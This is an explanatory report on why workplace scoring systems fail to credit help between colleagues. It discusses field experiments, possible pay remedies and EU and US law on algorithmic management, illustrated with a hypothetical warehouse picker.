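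Being one standard deviation above average at helping teammates improved the team's results 63% as much as being one standard deviation above average at scoring. At about 93 possessions a game, that is roughly 1.6 points a game for helping and 2.5 for scoring. Chris Andersen was a below-average scorer, but his effect on his teammates' scoring was two and a half standard deviations above average, and he ranked among the ten most effective players in the league.

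Teams paid much more for scoring than for helping. Over the period studied, players one standard deviation better at scoring earned 46% more, while those one standard deviation better at helping earned about 10% more. Arcidiacono and colleagues conclude that teams undervalued helping by more than a factor of five relative to scoring, though these two percentages suggest a factor closer to three. Part of the gap may arise because the estimates of helping are noisier and because teams pay high scorers for attracting an audience. Even so, human managers with plenty of data and strong reasons to win seem to have paid too little for helping.

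Few employers could copy the method. The average player took part in 13,801 possessions, whereas a depot worker has about 250 shifts a year. A shift's total is more informative than one possession, but not by enough to make up for having so few shifts. Terry College of Business' *Most valuable colleagues* quotes one of the researchers, Josh Kinsler, as saying that firms would need data on who works with whom, as well as on individual and team output.

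Team changes also have to be unrelated to how well the team would have done anyway. If Ana's supervisor always puts her on shifts with newcomers, those shifts will produce less than others, and a careless analyst would blame Ana. Arcidiacono and colleagues had a similar worry about coaches who substitute players according to the state of the game. When they left out the final quarter, where this is most likely, the new player rankings correlated with the originals at about 0.8. That is reassuring for research, but differences of that size in workers' rankings would still change many people's bonuses.

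Two further problems apply particularly to help. Some help lasts after the helper has gone. Once Ana has taught Tomas to handle damaged labels, he works faster whether or not she is there, so comparing his shifts with and without her misses the effect of her teaching. Breaking up stable teams to find out who is helpful may also reduce help, because colleagues who expect to work together for years have more reason to do each other favours.

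### What simpler remedies need to know

None of the following remedies requires the employer to know what the team would have made without somebody.

| Remedy | What the employer must know | What it credits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker link between score and pay | What it already counts | Nobody, but helping costs the helper less | Output falls |
| A manager's judgement beside the score | What the manager sees and hears | Help the manager notices | Favouritism, or help out of sight |
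| Team bonus | The team's result | Everyone in the team | Free-riding |
| Bonus divided by colleagues | Colleagues' opinions | Help that colleagues value | Deals between friends |
| Help as a paid duty | Time spent helping | Time, whatever it achieved | False claims, or help that nobody planned |

The easiest change is to make less depend on the score. In the multitask model, a lower bonus for output leaves workers more effort for helping others. An employer can get much of this benefit by using the score only to check that workers meet a minimum. Ana picks 80 items an hour while picking, so the depot's target of 75 leaves her 28 minutes for everything else in a shift of seven and a half hours. A minimum of 65, with no reward for exceeding it, would leave her 84 minutes. Some people will pick more slowly, however, and an employer with little need for teamwork may lose more than it gains.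 A lower minimum also only stops Ana's lesson from counting against her, without giving her credit for it.

### A manager with the figures

A manager can credit work that the score leaves out, but has limited time to find out who did it. *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Manthei and Sliwka, 2018) describes an experiment at a German retail bank in 2003. When a branch reached its profit target, its manager divided a bonus pool among the employees. Most managers had to judge how much each person had contributed. In 23 of more than 250 branches, the bank gave managers figures on the profit each employee had brought in and told them to use the figures to set targets and divide the pool.

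Profits in those branches rose by about 2%, and by more than 5% in the largest fifth, where a manager had more people to keep track of. Branches with six or fewer full-time equivalent staff had no clear gain overall. Their profits from investment products rose by 28%, but their profits from loans, the bank's main product, fell by nearly 3%. Employees had apparently moved their effort towards products that managers had previously paid less attention to.

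This is good evidence that figures can improve a manager's judgement when they cover nearly everything the employer values. We can learn little from it about help between colleagues, which the bank did not measure. If an employee spent an hour teaching a colleague to sell investments, the bank would have credited the resulting profit to the colleague. The new figures might have made managers less likely to reward that hour, or given them more time to find out about it.

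The figures also gave employees a reason to time their sales. Employees arranged about 11% more customer appointments as soon as the bank announced the change, but profits rose only once the individual figures began to count. Manthei and Sliwka found signs that employees had delayed sales until then.

A promise to reward help also has to be credible, because Ana can't prove how much her help was worth. Manthei and Sliwka cite earlier work, including a 1994 paper by Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, in which an owner pays a promised bonus to protect a reputation for keeping promises. The more the owner would lose by breaking the promise, the more credible it is. If the owner has a fairly good metric to use instead, losing the workers' trust does less damage, so a better metric could make the promise less credible. A fixed bonus pool like the bank's avoids part of this problem, because the employer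 saves nothing by underrating somebody. But it doesn't make managers fair, and they differ widely in how much credit they give for help.

### A bonus for the whole shop

A team bonus rewards help without anyone having to identify it. In *Team Incentives and Performance* (2015), Friebel, Heinz and colleagues tested one at a German bakery chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees. The firm measured sales only for whole shops, and its staff did whatever needed doing, from running the oven to serving customers.

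For three months in 2014, the researchers randomly assigned about half the shops to a bonus scheme. A shop that met its monthly sales target received €100, plus €50 for each percentage point above it, up to €300. Eligible staff shared the money in proportion to their hours. In a mid-sized shop, one percentage point meant selling about ten more rolls, two more loaves, two more sandwiches and four more cups of coffee a day.

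Sales rose by about 3%. Each dollar spent on the bonus brought in $3.80 of sales and $2.10 of operating profit, and the researchers found no effect on staff turnover or job satisfaction. The shops served more customers, apparently because staff worked faster at busy times, but customers did not buy more per visit.

Some of that extra speed probably came from staff helping each other. Shop assistants told the researchers that queues move faster when one person runs the till while another hands over the goods. On a quiet shift, staff can also bake bread or make sandwiches for the busier shift that follows. An individual sales bonus would discourage both, because somebody else would get credit for the sale. But Friebel and colleagues did not measure how often people helped each other, so the 3% may partly reflect people working harder at their own tasks.

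The usual objection to team bonuses is that people may free-ride, letting others do the work because each person gets only a share of what their own effort adds. If C gives up 6 units of individual output to raise A and B by 5 each, the team gains 4, but C's equal share rises by only 1.3. In a team of 30, it would rise by 0.13. The table of rules above gives equal shares the right limit of 14, but in a large team the incentive is so small that any extra effort could outweigh it.

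Computer simulations show the same dilution. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, agents that all received the team's reward eventually performed as well as possible. Agents given a form of difference reward learned far faster, because each agent's reward showed the effect of its own choices.

In the bakeries, free-riding was less of a problem than this suggests. A typical shop had about five eligible employees, so an extra percentage point brought each of them only around €10 a month. Sales still rose. If anything, the effect was stronger in larger shops, though these had only a few more people.

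Leaving people out of the bonus did more damage. For tax reasons, the firm excluded staff in "mini-jobs" (a German category of low-paid part-time work), who made up about 30% of employees. The bonus had no effect in shops where they worked a large share of the hours. Friebel and colleagues take this as a sign that employees' efforts depend on each other, and that staff with a bonus could not pressure those without one into working harder. A warehouse that relies on agency workers should therefore include them in its bonus.

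### Letting colleagues divide the bonus

Colleagues often know who helped, so an employer could give each member of a team $100 a month to divide among the others. Each dollar given to one colleague would leave a dollar less for the rest, whereas thanking one colleague doesn't limit how many others a person can thank.

If A and B in the team of three are honest, they give everything to C, who might give them $50 each. C then ends up with $200, and A and B with $50 each. But if A and B agree to give their money to each other, they each get $150 and C gets nothing. The deal gains each of them $100 a month and is hard to prove, since A can always say that B was helpful.

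A larger team and a limit on each gift would make such deals less profitable. In a team of ten with a maximum of $20 per colleague, two friends could give each other only $20 each. But the limit would also apply to honest gifts, so Tomas could give Ana only $20 for a month of lessons, as much as he might give somebody who lent him a tape gun. Some people would also give money to whoever they like, or be afraid to leave out a colleague who might guess they had.

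It seems better to ask colleagues for information than to ask them to divide money. When answers don't directly earn anyone money, friends have less to gain from making a deal, and a manager can check a surprising answer by asking somebody else.

### Making help part of the job

If the depot made helping a paid duty, it would only need to know how long Ana spent on it. It could then take that time out of her score:

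score = items picked ÷ (paid hours − hours spent helping)

For Ana's shift, this gives 540 ÷ (7.5 − 0.75) = 80, her true picking speed, instead of 72. The call-centre trial of paired sales agents suggests that setting aside time can also lead workers to give help they otherwise wouldn't.

A picker could abuse the formula by falsely reporting time spent helping. Ben picks 570 items in a full shift, for a score of 76. If he falsely reports 45 minutes of helping, his score rises to 84. This matters a great deal if the depot ranks its pickers or pays for speed, but much less if it only requires a minimum score that Ben already meets. Protected time therefore works best when pay depends less on the score.

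Someone also has to be responsible for each duty. If the supervisor asks for volunteers to train newcomers, the same willing people will keep doing it, and in mixed groups they are more likely to be women. Taking turns is fairer, provided that everyone on the list can teach. But it doesn't work for mix-ups at the packing bench, because nobody can schedule those in advance.

### A scheme for Ana's depot

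Suppose that the depot has 12 pickers and six packers, who each work five shifts a week. A reasonable scheme would combine several of these remedies:

- Items per hour becomes a minimum of 65, averaged over four weeks. Newcomers are exempt for their first month. Nobody is ranked, and picking faster earns no bonus.
- Experienced pickers take turns to train newcomers. The software leaves this time out of their scores.
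- A button on the scanner covers help that nobody planned, for up to two hours a week. The worker doesn't have to give a reason or name the person they helped.
- Pickers and packers, including agency workers, share a monthly bonus for orders that leave complete, on time and from the right dock. They share it in proportion to their hours.
- Twice a year, the supervisor asks everyone in private whom they rely on. The answers help to decide whom to consider for promotion, but the supervisor doesn't turn them into a score.

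On the day she taught Tomas and sorted out the mix-up, Ana would have scored 80. Tomas's 60 extra items and the two pallets would have counted towards a bonus she shared. She would not have received their full value, but helping would no longer have threatened her job.

Even if all 12 pickers abused the scheme by using the button only to rest, the depot would lose only 24 of its 450 weekly picking hours, or about 5%. The bonus is more doubtful, because 18 people is a much larger group than a bakery team. Its main purpose is to give pickers and packers a common interest in fixing mistakes. A company with many depots could introduce the scheme in half of them, chosen at random, as the bakery chain did, and compare newcomers' progress, misdirected pallets and resignations between the two groups. With only one depot, it would be hard to separate the effect of the scheme from that of a good season.

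The depot would not record who asked for help, because people who fear a record of their questions may stop asking. It would also not estimate each person's share of the team's result, because the shifts of 18 people provide too little data to do so fairly. It would not log favours that take a minute, because logging them would take about as long as doing them.

It would also leave out Ana's kind word to the colleague at the packing bench, because counting it would mean listening in on their conversation. But if several people tell the supervisor in private that Ana keeps them going on bad days, the supervisor can take that into account when choosing the next team leader.

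## Can workers have omitted work counted?

Many workers have a right to learn something about how software scores them, and some can ask a person to review the result. But no general law in the EU or the United States appears to require employers to give credit for helping a colleague.

To overturn her warning for picking 72 items an hour, Ana would first need to learn that the depot divides her items by all her paid hours. She would then need to get the reason for the missing 45 minutes recorded and persuade someone with authority over her score to change it. Existing laws cover different parts of this process.

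| Law | Learn what the score contains | Add what it missed | Have a person change the result | Who can use it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU data protection) | Own data, and the logic of fully automated decisions | Yes, as a statement beside the data | Only for fully automated decisions with serious effects | Almost anyone who works in the EU |
| AI Act (EU) | That the employer uses the system | No | A person must oversee the system, but need not change a score | Nobody until December 2027, for the main duties |
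| Platform Work Directive (EU) | The main factors and their relative importance | In a request for review | Workers can demand a review and a written reply | Platform workers in the few countries with a national law |
| California's quota law | The quota, and in some cases one's own speed data | Only time spent on safety | No | Employees of large warehouse operators |

### Correcting the data without correcting the score

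Under the GDPR, Ana can ask the depot for a copy of her personal data, including her scans and scores. She can also have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding her own statement. This is the closest EU law comes to letting workers add work that a score left out. The depot would have to consider a note that she spent 20 minutes of the gap teaching Tomas.

However, the right of correction covers the data, not how the employer uses them, so the depot could accept every word of Ana's note and still divide by seven and a half hours. The EU's Court of Justice made a similar distinction in a 2017 case about a professional exam. It held that a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments were personal data, but that the candidate couldn't use the right of correction to fix wrong answers afterwards.

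Workers have stronger rights when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as a dismissal. They can give their side, contest the outcome and demand that a person step in. An employer can avoid this rule by having a manager make the decision, but the manager has to do more than sign off on what the software decided. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to block several drivers had been little more than symbolic.

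It is less clear what happens when a manager does think about the decision but relies heavily on the score. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the GDPR leaves room for interpretation here. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, raise the more basic objection that an employer can obey every data-protection rule and still set unreasonable targets.

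### What France lets Amazon record

A French case shows how far data protection can limit the measurements themselves. In December 2023, the data-protection authority, CNIL, fined Amazon France Logistique €32 million over the monitoring of its warehouse workers. One of its objections was that workers might have to justify every pause, according to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024). Amazon appealed, and the dispute centred on three indicators, described in PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*:

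- The "stow machine gun" indicator flags two scans less than 1.25 seconds apart while a worker is putting items into storage.
- The idle-time indicator records when a scanner has been inactive for more than ten minutes in a row.
- The latency indicator covers scanner activity just before and after scheduled breaks.

On 23 December 2025, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted all three and cut the fine to €15 million. It found that the indicators went no further than Amazon's legitimate interests required and did not intrude excessively on workers' privacy or working conditions, according to a summary in ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). Amazon had still broken the law by keeping all the indicators for 31 days without showing why it needed each of them for so long.

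Under these settings, the system would record both of Ana's absences, since each lasted over ten minutes, but it wouldn't record a nine-minute favour. The court treated the ten-minute threshold as a reason to consider the monitoring proportionate. The threshold also lets workers help someone briefly without needing approval. The case was about whether Amazon could collect and keep the figures, so it doesn't settle how a manager should treat a gap that a worker spent helping someone.

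Deleting records sooner could protect helpers from being questioned about gaps they no longer remember, as some of Amazon's American workers have been. But it could also remove evidence they need. Ana, for example, would need several weeks of records to show that her rate drops only on days when a newcomer starts.

### The AI Act and the sound of a voice

The AI Act classifies AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk. EPRS points out that the Act puts fewer duties on users of these systems, probably including employers, than on suppliers. Employers mainly have to inform workers before using the system and make sure a person oversees it. The Act also provides for an explanation of the AI's role in some decisions that seriously affect people. The EU planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026, but the duty of human oversight now starts in December 2027, according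 to Pannini and Benassi.

Even then, the Act may not help Ana. Her depot's software follows a formula that people wrote, and the Act generally doesn't treat such programs as AI. Aloisi and De Stefano describe this as one of the main gaps in EU law. A call-centre agent whose calls are scored by a language model would have more protection than a picker whose score comes from simple division, although the picker's score can leave out just as much work.

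Oversight also depends on how well the overseer understands the scoring. Many managers in the British call centres that Pannini and Benassi studied seemed to have a limited understanding of how it worked. Such a manager can check whether the software transcribed a call incorrectly, but is unlikely to notice that coaching earns no credit.

One part of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face or the sound of a voice. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does not cover the analysis of written text. Software that judges an agent's mood from their voice is therefore largely illegal in the EU, but software that rates the wording of a transcript may be allowed.

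The ban protects workers from an intrusive and unreliable kind of scoring. It also rules out one way of crediting work on morale, though few workers are likely to miss it. The depot couldn't use AI to check from a colleague's face or voice whether Ana's encouragement had cheered them up.

### New rights for platform workers, where they exist

The Platform Work Directive goes further than the AI Act. It gives platform workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a person review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains. Platforms must disclose the main factors behind automated decisions and how much each one counts. When a worker requests a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

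Suppose a platform suspends a courier for late deliveries, two of which were late because the courier had stopped to help a colleague after a crash. The courier can explain this, and a person has to consider it. If the suspension violated the courier's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. But the directive doesn't create a right to stop and help, so a platform that had recorded the delays correctly could explain its rule and keep the suspension.

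The directive may do more to make it possible for workers to help each other than to reward them for it. Platforms must give workers a way to contact each other privately, which could make workers less dependent on outside chat groups. Platforms must not monitor these conversations or process data about workers' private exchanges, so they can't use AI to search couriers' chats for good advice and reward those who gave it. This is a sensible trade-off because close surveillance can discourage workers from helping each other.

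Few couriers can use any of these rights yet. All but four of the 27 member states missed the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Lithuania seems to be the fourth, because Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, lists it with the other three.

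Until a country passes a law implementing a directive, workers there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. About half of the other 24 states were debating legislation, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Germany had not published a draft by late September and did not plan to extend the rules beyond platform work, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026).

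The Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could give ordinary employees similar rights. According to DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, the act aims to make algorithmic management decisions more transparent and human-centred and to protect against excessive monitoring. At the end of November, the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. Governments and the European Parliament would then have to agree on it, so employees are unlikely to benefit soon.

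### American quota laws

In the United States, the most specific rules are state laws on warehouse quotas. California passed the first in 2021, and New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon followed. California's law requires large warehouse operators to give each employee a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks, the time allowed and the penalty for falling short. Employees who think a quota has kept them from taking breaks or working safely can ask for their own speed data for the past 90 days. New York also lets workers request combined figures for colleagues in similar jobs, which is useful when an employer compares workers with each other.

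The laws also protect some activities. In California, an employer can't enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety laws. Washington requires quotas to allow for rest breaks, toilet visits, safety measures and any activity the employer requires for the work. Neither list includes helping a colleague.

Some help might still qualify. California treats the time workers spend complying with safety laws as productive time. If those laws require two people for a heavy lift, the second person has a good argument that the minutes count. The argument is weaker if only a company policy requires the second person. Washington's wording could support a claim in that case, at least if a manager has told someone to assist. Ana's lesson with Tomas would be hard to count under either law unless the depot had asked her to teach him.

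Whether these laws apply also depends on what counts as a quota. In 2024, California's Labor Commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas, and appealed. If comparing workers with each other doesn't count as setting a quota, the laws don't cover a system that gives workers an extra reason not to help each other.

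### Does any rule require employers to value this work?

The rules above mostly concern what workers may know and contest. A duty to value unmeasured work would go further by requiring employers to change what counts. California's safety rule is a narrow example. Another is the EU's Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026. For equal pay between men and women, it requires employers to judge the value of work by skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions, with the provision that "relevant soft skills shall not be undervalued".

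This could matter if a firm paid a mostly female group of coordinators less than a mostly male group of technicians and ignored the skill that coordination takes. But the directive compares the value of jobs, not the work each person does on a given day. Ana and Ben have the same job, so it would do little to help Ana get credit for her work during the 45 minutes that Ben spent picking.

Collective agreements can be more precise. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, the pay agreement for the metal and electrical industry includes cooperation among the criteria that employers can use to appraise performance for pay. A supervisor may still fail to notice when a worker helps others, but the worker can then point to a written criterion. The agreement predates today's AI systems, which suggests that employers and unions can negotiate about what counts without a special law on algorithms.

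German works councils, which employees elect, have considerable power over scoring. An employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor performance and to adopt general principles for appraising staff. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council at Ana's depot could therefore refuse a formula that divides by all paid hours and insist on excluding time spent teaching. None of the individual rights in the table would let Ana do this herself.

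Unions elsewhere have more often limited how a score is used than changed what goes into it. For example, the Teamsters' contract with the American delivery company UPS generally prevents the company from dismissing a driver based solely on GPS data, except for dishonesty. This gives a driver a chance to explain why the van was stopped. The two Swedish logistics companies that replaced output measures with qualitative assessments went further by changing what managers judged.

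Workers can achieve less when they are consulted late. Pannini and Benassi found that British call centres often consulted workers' representatives only after deciding to adopt AI. By then, the employer may have paid for software whose criteria are hard to change. David Espinosa Gutiérrez of UNI Europa, a federation of service-sector unions, argues in Finunions' *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026) that workers can't negotiate properly without information about a system.

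Consulting workers need not make the technology less productive. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms where consultation preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to show what would happen elsewhere, particularly where employers and worker representatives have less experience working together.

### The employers' case

Employers can reasonably object that these rights cost money. Suppose 5% of a firm's 1,000 workers ask for a review each week and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take about 17 hours a week, nearly half a full-time job. The firm would also have to keep records, train reviewers and get legal advice. Large companies can spread these costs over many workers, but smaller ones may find them a burden. In an October 2026 survey that Aloisi and De Stefano cite, 42% of small and medium-sized EU businesses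 and somewhat larger "mid-caps" already used AI or algorithmic management.

A small firm may also not know how its software works. If a vendor chose the weights and treats them as a trade secret, the employer can't explain them to Ana. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to remain responsible for the software they buy, and vendors to be accountable for its flaws too. This seems right, because otherwise neither might be held responsible for a bad score. An employer could protect itself by asking for the weights before signing the contract.

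Disclosing how a score works can also make it easier to game. But secrecy doesn't prevent gaming for long, as Amazon workers' scanner tricks show, and people who don't know the rules can't tell whether helping will count against them.

The more serious objection is that human discretion can bring back favouritism. Managers already differ widely in how much credit they give for help, and a right to review could make workers' treatment more unequal. Confident workers and those who get on well with their manager are more likely to ask for a review and to succeed. A shy picker might keep her warning even though she spent as long helping as a colleague whose warning was removed.

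Employers can avoid some of this by writing protected teaching time into the rules, so workers don't have to ask for it as a favour. Somebody still has to decide whether to excuse workers for unplanned help, such as the 25 minutes at the packing bench. The depot could have a second manager review refusals and compare how often each supervisor excuses people on different shifts. This would add to the cost, but it would show if one supervisor excused only friends.
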